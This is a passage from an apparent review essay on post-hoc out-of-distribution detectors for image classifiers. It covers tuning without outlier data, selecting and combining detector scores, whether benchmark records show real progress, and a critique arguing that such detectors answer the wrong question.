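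Copying a value from a paper is risky too. Djurisic and colleagues report that the best percentile for ASH on ImageNet is 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. On CIFAR-10 it is 95 for both, and on CIFAR-100 it is 85 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. Krumpl and colleagues note that default values usually come from ordinarily trained networks, so keeping them could put a detector at a disadvantage on networks trained differently.

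### Stand-in outliers

Researchers therefore tune on substitutes, and each kind of substitute rests on an assumption:

- **Noise.** Sun, Guo and Li set ReAct's percentile with images of Gaussian noise. This assumes that the value that best separates photographs from noise also separates known objects from unknown ones.
- **Altered ID images.** Small changes to the pixels push a training-type image towards a wrong class. This assumes that real outliers disturb the network in a similar way.
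- **Other real images.** OpenOOD tunes on Tiny ImageNet pictures for CIFAR and on OpenImage-O pictures for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues follow the same protocol. This assumes that future outliers will look like those collections.
- **Held-out classes.** Removing some known classes from the training data turns them into outliers. This assumes that unknown classes will resemble the known ones.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, propose a version of the last approach:

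1. Remove M randomly chosen classes from the training set and train a new network of the same design on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
3. Find the detector settings that best separate the removed classes from the remaining ones, averaged over all the new networks.
4. Use those settings on the original network, which was trained on every class.

They compared it with noise and altered images on five detectors. Two of these have several settings. VRA has three, and PLF, a more flexible piecewise linear function that reshapes each feature, has seven. The table gives AUROC averaged over the individual OpenOOD test sets, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

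| Detector | CIFAR-100: noise | Altered | Held-out | ImageNet: noise | Altered | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| ASH | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| ReAct | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| VRA | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

When the detectors are tuned on noise, ASH ranks second on CIFAR-100 and PLF ranks last. Tuning on held-out classes swaps their places, although ASH's own result hardly changes. A paper that tuned every detector on noise would therefore greatly understate how well PLF can perform. On ImageNet, the ranking is the same with either tuning set, but the nearest-neighbour detector scores 11 points lower when tuned on noise. ReAct does best there when tuned on noise, which is how its designers tuned it.

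Tuning on held-out classes helps most when a detector has many settings, since a flexible function tuned on noise can fit the noise's quirks. Mondal and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit. They write that their method gives PLF its best result on all five ImageNet test sets with the ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three.

They also claim that their method loses little compared with tuning on OpenOOD's real images. That holds for detectors with one setting, which never lose more than 1.7 points. But PLF on ImageNet drops from 95.27% to 91.90% on far-OOD, while rising from 76.82% to 78.08% on near-OOD. Both changes make sense because removed classes are near-OOD by construction, whereas OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of its far-OOD test sets.

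The method also has to choose M, and its rule is questionable. It picks the M at which the tuned detector best separates the simulated outliers, which may simply be the M that produces the easiest outliers. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the M it picked for ASH, nearest neighbours and PLF gave the lowest or joint-lowest test average of the values tried, with a loss of about 0.9 points each time. Mondal and colleagues use the same rule to choose the strength of the noise, which could likewise favour noise that is easy to detect.

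This requires training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. The classifier in use stays unchanged, but the user needs the full training set and probably the original training recipe, because the recipe strongly affects detectors. Someone who downloaded a trained network may have neither.

Krumpl and colleagues describe their detectors as needing no outliers, but they tuned the settings on a validation set that contained some. SCALE's first place in their mean ranks therefore shows how it performs with a well-chosen percentile. They tuned no setting for GRAM, so its result is closer to what a user without outliers would get.

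### Choosing among detectors

The choice of detector is one more setting. Suppose someone has three detectors and two stand-in outlier sets, with these AUROC values:

| Detector | Noise | Held-out classes | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 67 | **83** | 67 |
| B | 76 | **84** | 80 | 76 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 79 | **78** |

Detector A performs best on noise, and detector B performs best on held-out classes. Choosing by average performance across the two sets selects A, but choosing by worst-case performance selects detector C, even though C is not the best on either set.

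Taking the average assumes that half of the future outliers will behave like noise. AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the separate values, so it is easy to recalculate for a different share. If only 20% behave like noise, A scores 73.4%, B 82.4% and C 78.4%, so B is the best choice. A has the highest expected AUROC only if more than 42.5% of the outliers behave like noise.

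C is not the best detector for any mixture of the two sets, but its AUROC is at least 78% on all of them. That guarantee is useful when avoiding a bad failure matters more than a few points of average performance. However, it covers only mixtures of these two sets, and not, for example, the black frames from a covered camera. The worst-case rule can also make the choice depend only on the hardest set. If every detector does worst on near-OOD images, the rule picks the best near-OOD detector.

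### SABRE

Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, select detectors with the help of a small labelled sample from the place where the system will be used. They work with CLIP-type encoders and a pool of nine detectors. Three language-model agents divide the work. The Selector picks which detector to run next on an image, up to a budget of three. The Reporter summarises the evidence so far. The Analyst measures each detector's AUROC on the labelled sample and gives it the weight

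w = max(0, 2 · AUROC − 1).

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, one with 55% gets 0.1, and one at or below chance gets zero. The final score is the weighted average of the scores from the detectors that the Selector ran, after those scores are put on a common scale.

The zero weight matters because some detectors tend to rank outliers as more typical than known classes on some data, and averaging such a detector with a sound one cancels part of the useful signal. With one CLIP encoder, energy reached 98.5% AUROC when the known classes came from ImageNet and the outliers from iNaturalist. On microscope images of bowel tissue with some tissue types held out, energy fell to 43.6%, which is worse than chance, while Mahalanobis reached 79.6%.

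On that tissue test, the Selector alone scored 47.4%, and adding the Reporter raised this to 51.8%. Adding the Analyst's weights raised it to 76.3%. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, and running all nine with those weights gave 78.7%. The gain therefore comes from measuring the detectors on labelled data, and the language models' choices have no visible benefit here. SABRE does reduce computation, averaging 2.6 detector runs per image instead of nine.

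It also doesn't solve the problem of missing outliers, because half of the 150 images in its default sample are outliers, and the sample comes from the same domain as the test. Anyone with such a sample could run all the detectors on it and keep the best. Wisell and Sekeh report 79.9% for the best single detector and say that a deployed system could not identify it in advance, but their own sample would give a good indication. The sample is too small to separate detectors with similar scores, since with 75 images of each kind, the measured AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of nearly five points.

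SABRE usually performs almost as well as the best single detector, but not better. On tissue from an unrelated source, where no detector in the pool exceeded about 54% with this encoder, SABRE reached only 51.4%.

### Combining scores as statistical tests

Another option is to use several scores instead of choosing one. Their scales differ, so *Combine and Conquer* (2024) first turns each score into a p-value, the share of ID images that score no higher than the new image. If 30 of 1,000 ID images do, the p-value is 0.03. For ID images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale, and calculating them requires no outliers.

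*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists several standard ways to merge p-values. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of scores and rejects the image if the result is at most 0.05. Fisher's method sums −2 log p over the scores, and for three independent scores it rejects the image if the sum exceeds 12.6.

The two methods detect different patterns. Bonferroni flags an image with p-values of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.70 as an outlier (0.03), but Fisher does not (10.9). If the p-values are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, Fisher flags the image (18.1) and Bonferroni does not (0.12). Bonferroni suits outliers that one score detects clearly, and Fisher suits those that are slightly unusual on every score, so choosing between them again requires a guess about the outliers.

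Scores from one network are also far from independent. Energy and the maximum logit are nearly the same number, so Fisher's method would count their evidence twice. Setting the threshold on ID images corrects the false-alarm rate but does not ensure that the test catches outliers. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that a simple sum of scores flags some kinds of outliers no more often than it flags ID images. An outlier that lowers one score and raises another can leave the sum unchanged. A test based on the ordered p-values guarantees a minimum level of detection, though the sum does better on some outliers.

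Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, tested combinations of 28 scores. They tried four ways of combining them:

- a majority vote, with ties counting as OOD;
- the share of ID images that look no more unusual than the new image on every score at once;
- a smooth model of that share, using a copula, a function that describes how the scores depend on one another;
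- nested regions that enclose the typical combinations of ID scores.

They searched for good sets of scores in three ways, one of which was to test all 378 pairs. The last column below gives the best of the twelve resulting AUROC values, so it somewhat overstates performance.

| Test | Best single score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 96.8 |
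| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 95.8 |

Combining scores gives worthwhile gains on five of the six tests. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the best pair never beat the best single score, although Novello and colleagues write that every search strategy improved on it in every test. Using more than four scores brought no further benefit.

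These figures assume that the user has examples of the outliers in the test, because the search used half of the images from each OOD test set. The best set of scores also changed from test to test, as the best single score does. With the copula method, the best set for CIFAR-10 near-OOD was nearest neighbours and energy, while the best set for ImageNet-200 far-OOD had four scores, three of them using ASH, ReAct or SCALE. All six selected sets included nearest neighbours or ViM, which suggests that a distance or a residual adds information that logits lack.

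For users without example outliers, Novello and colleagues searched on substitute datasets. Many of the sets of scores they found offered a better trade-off between near- and far-OOD performance than any single score. But the procedure returns between 9 and 18 candidates, depending on the search, and the user still has to pick one.

### A fixed combination

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, fix the combination in advance. Their detector uses three signals:

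1. The energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on ID images.
2. The fragility of the decision, based on the gap between the top logit and the next four, and on how quickly that gap changes with the features.
3. The change in the class probabilities when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

TriScore standardises each signal using up to 5,000 ID images and gives more weight to signals that are unusually high. The weight is proportional to exp(r/0.6), where r is how far the signal exceeds its threshold, set at the 90th ID percentile for energy and the 70th for the other two. If energy exceeds its threshold by 1.2 and the others stay below theirs, energy gets 79% of the weight.

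On ordinary OOD images, TriScore averaged 82.67% AUROC over a ResNet-50, a RegNet and two transformers, and seven of the 15 other detectors did better. Gursoy and Mansard emphasise that it never fell below 80% on any network, while ASH fell to 52.38% and SCALE to 66.97% on a ViT. But some single detectors were also this stable. In the same tests, GEN averaged 86.23% and never fell below 83%, and ViM and nearest neighbours stayed above 80%.

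TriScore's advantage is on images altered to fool the classifier, where it had the best mean AUROC on all four networks. Those means were still only 62% to 72%, and TriScore does not withstand an attacker who targets the detector itself. It also needs three forward and three backward passes per image.

### Advice for practitioners

Krumpl and colleagues recommend choosing a detector according to how the classifier was trained. For a plainly trained network, they consider the detectors that lead established benchmarks reliable. For one with advanced training or strong regularisation, they prefer scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. In other cases, they recommend testing detectors on the network in question.

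Their results for the ordinary network support the first part, but only for ResNet-50s and everyday photographs. On medical images, Gutbrod and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH performed far worse than Mahalanobis.

There is less evidence for the second part of the advice. ReAct's collapse on the TorchVision 2 network and GRAM's stability fit it, but SCALE still has the best mean rank, and only about a dozen of the 56 networks have the heavy regularisation it concerns. GEN is also stable at high accuracy, so distances and feature statistics are not the only options. Stability alone does not make a detector good, since KL matching does not decline at all and still ranks low.

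## Whether the published record shows steady progress

New post-hoc detectors usually arrive with a table in which they have the lowest error. Reading those tables in order of publication gives the impression of a field that improves every year or two. That impression depends on four premises:

1. Each new method beat its predecessors on a shared test.
2. The comparisons were fair.
3. The gains are larger than chance variation and hold on other networks.
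4. The test represents the problem that detectors have to solve in use.

Whether the published record shows steady progress also depends on what progress means. The best reported scores can improve even if newer methods are no better on average across networks and outliers. Newer methods can also be better on average without consistently beating older ones. A method that won in every setting could still leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

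### The succession of records

Many of these papers use Huang and Li's test with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for the scores usually presented as a succession. Xu and colleagues report the figures for SCALE, and Djurisic and colleagues list the others.

| Score | Year | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2016 | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 |
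| Energy | 2020 | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| ReAct | 2021 | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| DICE with ReAct | 2021 | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 |
| ASH-B | 2022 | 14.21 | 22.08 | 33.45 | 21.17 | 22.73 |
| ASH-S | 2022 | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 |
| SCALE | 2023 | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 |

Records on this test have clearly improved. The mean fell from 67% to 20% in seven years, and Hassan and colleagues reached 17% in 2026 by combining Catalyst with ReAct.

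Results on the individual datasets improved much less regularly. Excluding ASH-B, there are five steps from MSP to SCALE, and only the step from energy to ReAct lowered FPR95 on all four datasets.

ASH-S had a mean FPR95 8.6 points lower than ReAct's. The rate fell by 35.4 points on Textures and 8.9 on iNaturalist, but it rose by 3.8 on SUN and 5.9 on Places, so ReAct remained the better choice for detecting unfamiliar scenes. Without Textures, ReAct averages 26.1% and ASH-S 26.4%, so the whole lead depends on that dataset. Textures is also the smallest of the four, and weighting every image equally would shrink the lead to 5.4 points.

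ASH-B is better evidence of progress because it beats ReAct on all four sets. Its margin is 26.1 points on Textures, 6.2 on iNaturalist and 2.1 on SUN, but only 0.4 on Places. The Places margin is about 40 images out of 10,000, roughly the standard error of either method's figure. Results on Places have hardly changed since ReAct, and SCALE is slightly worse there than ReAct was. More than half of the images in Places contain a known object, so even a lower figure would be hard to interpret.

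The usual succession also leaves out older methods that outperform some of the newer ones. ODIN, from 2017, has a mean FPR95 of 56.48% on the ImageNet test, slightly better than energy, which appeared three years later. On CIFAR-100, Djurisic and colleagues list an FPR95 of 58.14% for ODIN and 55.37% for Mahalanobis, compared with 68.45% for energy and 62.27% for ReAct. ODIN and ReAct have almost the same AUROC there, at 84.49% and 84.47%. DICE, at 49.72%, was the first of the newer line of methods to beat Mahalanobis on FPR95. ODIN has settings to tune and energy does not, so tuning may account for part of ODIN's good results.

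Authors sometimes describe their gains as more uniform than they are. Djurisic and colleagues write that all versions of ASH far outperform the existing baselines on CIFAR. But ASH-P's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 64.53%, which is worse than that of ODIN, Mahalanobis, ReAct and DICE.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

Djurisic and colleagues ran their own method on the ResNet-50 but took the figures for earlier methods from published papers. They did the same for CIFAR, taking the baseline figures from the DICE paper. Copying saves computing time and does no harm if both groups use the same network, images and definitions, but small mismatches are easy to overlook.

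Papers disagree on how much accuracy ReAct loses when the classifier also predicts from the clipped features. Djurisic and colleagues report a drop from 76.13% to 73.75%, or 2.4 points. In Sun, Guo and Li's own results, the network starts at 75.08%, so the drop is only 1.3 points. The larger figure seems to combine Djurisic and colleagues' starting accuracy with Sun, Guo and Li's final accuracy. It makes ReAct appear to lose much more accuracy than ASH-S, which loses 1.15 points when it prunes 90% of the features.

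The two definitions of FPR95 can cause much larger errors. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) reran many of these scores on OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets, setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. Xu and colleagues used OpenOOD's own evaluation, which treats OOD as the positive class. The table compares the two groups' ResNet-50 results, with Xu and colleagues' near- and far-OOD results combined into a mean over the five sets.

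| Score | AUROC, 2026 rerun | AUROC, OpenOOD | FPR95, 2026 rerun | FPR95, OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.21 | 81.55 | 68.59 | 57.15 |
| Energy | 83.71 | 84.03 | 64.91 | 50.46 |
| ReAct | 86.92 | 87.15 | 50.72 | 42.49 |
| ASH-S | 89.53 | 89.73 | 40.20 | 34.93 |
| SCALE | 90.24 | 90.46 | 38.97 | 33.82 |

The AUROCs agree to within 0.4 points, so the two groups almost certainly tested the same detectors on the same network. But the FPR95 values differ by 5 to 14 points, probably because the groups defined FPR95 differently. A paper that copied energy's FPR95 of 64.91% and computed its own result with the other definition could report a 14-point improvement for a detector identical to energy.

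This probably also explains why MSP does so much better in some later papers. Its FPR95 on Places is 73.99% in the series above but 58.26% in Regmi's results, although the AUROCs are close, at 79.76% and 80.55%. SCALE's FPR95 on Places is 39 points lower than MSP's in the first set of results and 22 points lower in Regmi's.

Still, both sets of results support the order. Under either definition, MSP is the worst of the five scores, followed by energy, ReAct, ASH-S and then SCALE, the best. Kim and colleagues propose a new method to replace SCALE, so they had little reason to overstate its performance.

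Tuning is harder to equalise. Authors know their own method best and have the most reason to find good settings for it. Xu and colleagues used the 85th percentile for both ASH-S and SCALE, which is fair only if that value suits both equally well. When Guglielmo and Masana gave each method its best setting, SCALE still led ASH-S by one point in FPR95 on this network, so unequal tuning doesn't explain SCALE's improvement over ASH-S.

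A method can also set a record because of which methods it is compared with. Kim and colleagues' main comparison covers scores based on logits and activation shaping, and they acknowledge that distance-based scores still perform better. Their method has an AUROC of 82.92% with a ViT-B/16, while Relative Mahalanobis, from 2021, has 87.60% on OpenOOD's leaderboard with what appears to be the same network.

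Unfair comparisons can make progress look much larger than it is, as research on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, shows. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined papers that claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Many of those papers had compared methods under different conditions or used test results to guide training. When Musgrave and his co-authors tested the methods under the same conditions, the newer ones were barely better than the old ones.

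Progress in post-hoc detection has held up better than progress in metric learning. On the same ResNet-50 and the same images, SCALE's AUROC is nine points above MSP's. Fair comparisons are also easier because every post-hoc detector can run on the same trained classifier, whereas each new metric-learning loss requires training another network. But even a fair comparison on one classifier may provide little evidence about how the detectors perform on others.

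### Chance variation and other networks

Many of the recent steps are small. On CIFAR-10, Djurisic and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 20.23% for ASH-B and 20.83% for DICE, with a spread of 1.58 points around the DICE figure. On the ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues' method beats SCALE by 0.32 points. ImageNet papers usually test one trained copy of each network, so their results can't show whether such small leads would hold with a different training seed. The 27-point fall from energy to ReAct, however, is far too large to be due to chance in which test images were used.

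SCALE has the best mean rank in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, well ahead of MSP. This is the best evidence that the newer methods have improved on average across training recipes. But GRAM, from 2020, was close behind SCALE, so three years of work on ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE produced a small and uncertain lead over a detector that the main comparisons in the ASH and SCALE papers don't include.

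Those ranks also come only from ResNet-50s, whose features are never negative. Kim and colleagues tested ten ImageNet architectures, including seven whose features can be negative. The table gives the mean FPR95 for each group. It also includes Anti-coh, which is Kim and colleagues' own method, and OptFS, which uses training images to estimate how to rescale the features.

| Score | Year | Three networks without negative features | Seven networks with negative features | All ten |
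|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2016 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 65.5 |
| Energy | 2020 | 65.6 | 74.9 | 72.1 |
| ReAct | 2021 | 53.8 | 70.8 | 65.7 |
| ASH-S | 2022 | 43.6 | 97.5 | 81.3 |
| SCALE | 2023 | 41.7 | 82.7 | 70.4 |
| OptFS | 2024 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Anti-coh | 2026 | 41.1 | 57.8 | 52.8 |

From MSP to SCALE, FPR95 falls with every new method on the three networks without negative features, which are two ResNets and a MobileNetV2. On the other seven, energy, ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE all have a worse average than MSP, and SCALE is worse than MSP on every one. Over all ten networks, MSP has the lowest mean FPR95 of the five older scores, although ReAct has a slightly higher AUROC (82.05% against 80.97%).

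The last two rows are more encouraging. Negative features distort SCALE's ratio, so Anti-coh starts by computing the ratio from absolute values. For the features (4, 3, −1, −1, −1) from the earlier example, this raises the ratio from 0.57 to 1.43, the same as if all the features were positive. This change alone lowers SCALE's mean FPR95 over the ten networks from 70.4% to 56.2%.

The second part of Anti-coh looks at how the features contribute to the top logit. If the positive contributions add up to 7 and the negative ones to −1, the negative share is

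A = 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.125.

This share tends to be larger for OOD images, so the method subtracts a multiple of it from the ratio before taking the exponential. The subtraction lowers the mean FPR95 to 52.8%.

These results suggest that activation shaping has improved on average since 2023, once researchers began designing it for more than one kind of network. However, the results come from the designers of the winning method, and seven of the ten networks have the problem the method was built to solve. Kim and colleagues also report that Anti-coh does worse than several baselines on CIFAR-100.

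Distance-based scores have improved over a longer period across networks. Over Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet classifiers, mean FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance (2018) and 34.9% for its normalised version (2025). Detection improved on average, but not steadily, since energy was no better than MSP on those networks. Normalising also made detection worse on a few of them.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

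Better benchmark results matter only if the benchmark reflects the real problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the trouble lies deeper than the choice of test images. Their argument has four steps:

1. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart.
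3. Feature-based scores therefore measure whether an input produces unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose.
4. An unknown object can have ordinary features and a confident label, while a known object can be ambiguous. Changing the score can't correct these errors, because the classifier never learned the information that would be needed.

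In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance then separated images of dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

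Li and colleagues found the opposite error on ImageNet. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When they compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%.

#### Missing information and irrelevant information

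Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much error would remain with any feature-based score. They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using labelled ID and OOD images. No real detector has such examples, so they treat this classifier's performance as a ceiling and call its remaining error irreducible.

Next they gave Mahalanobis distance some of the same help. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, with the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

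So the features often contain the necessary information, but Mahalanobis distance combines it with many irrelevant directions that obscure it. Nobody can discard those directions in advance, because which ones are useful depends on the outliers. The 32 directions that helped a small vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

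#### Why a better model of the known images may not help

Modeling the ID data more accurately and flagging improbable values can fail, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

A perfect model of the ID data peaks at 0, so it ranks values by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that peaks very far to the left fits the ID data very poorly, but it gives lower density to larger values. This ranking is the best possible here because larger values are always more likely to be outliers, and its AUROC is 92.1%.

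The ideal score is the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID),

and a model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. Ranking by ID density is ideal if outliers are equally likely everywhere, which is the assumption behind Sun and colleagues' proof for nearest neighbours. In the example, they are concentrated on one side.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. They took the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance for a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. As they did this, the model fit the ID data increasingly poorly, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

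#### What other remedies achieved

Li and colleagues tried several workarounds. Adding the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores improved detection for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

They also trained a classifier with an extra class for outliers, using keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. It correctly classified bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but failed to classify hamsters and mice that way, since they are closer to porcupines.

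Larger networks and more training data helped, but DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD by their measure. Part of the benefit of pretraining may also be an artefact of the test. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have seen the supposedly unknown classes. OpenOOD's SSB-hard has the same source, so high near-OOD scores from such networks are hard to interpret.

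#### Replies to the criticism

Calling the measured error "irreducible" is too strong, because a non-linear score might separate images that a linear classifier confuses. The limit also applies only to the last layer's features, whereas GRAM uses earlier layers. No score computed from the features can distinguish two images whose features are identical, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

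The error rates that Li and colleagues report are also specific to the scores they tested, which include confidence scores, distance scores and ViM, but not ReAct, ASH or SCALE. The average FPR95 of MSP was 66.5% over 14 models and three OOD sets. They conclude that such scores miss most outliers, and they describe MSP as still highly competitive. With a ResNet-50 on Textures, however, they report 66.2% for MSP, while Djurisic and colleagues report 11.93% for ASH-S. Li and colleagues' argument applies in principle to ReAct, ASH and SCALE, because these methods use the same features, but the error rates do not.

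Some of the failures are also open to dispute. Li and colleagues show that logit-based scores do no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra, which is a known class, in that category, so at least some confident answers there may be correct. In a test with text, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a different source. Those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so a detector that defines "outside" by class should accept them. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it.

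Their criticism also applies to detectors that are not post-hoc, because the ideal ratio requires some knowledge of the outliers, and any detector built without examples of them has to make an assumption about them. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but their own extra class worked only for outliers like those in its training set. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that any one score can be best for every kind of outlier. Existing scores may still be useful, since an imperfect proxy can catch most of the outliers that a particular user meets.

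#### The results on near-OOD images

If the critics are right about missing information, better scores should help least when outliers resemble the known classes. The OpenOOD results for a ResNet-50 fit that expectation. Xu and colleagues list these FPR95 values:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 | 51.47 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.51 | 46.67 |
| Energy | 68.56 | 38.40 |
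| ReAct | 66.75 | 26.31 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 16.86 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 16.53 |

Far-OOD errors fell by two thirds from MSP to SCALE, but near-OOD errors fell by less than a tenth. Energy and ReAct did worse on near-OOD images than both MSP and temperature scaling, a calibration method from 2017.

Progress looks slightly better when measured by AUROC. Known objects in the test images limit AUROC to about 90% on the near-OOD sets, so MSP's 76.02% left room for an improvement of roughly 14 points. SCALE reaches 81.36%, a gain of just over five points. On this network, detecting clearly unfamiliar images is much closer to being solved than it was in 2016, but most of the achievable improvement on similar-looking classes has yet to be achieved.
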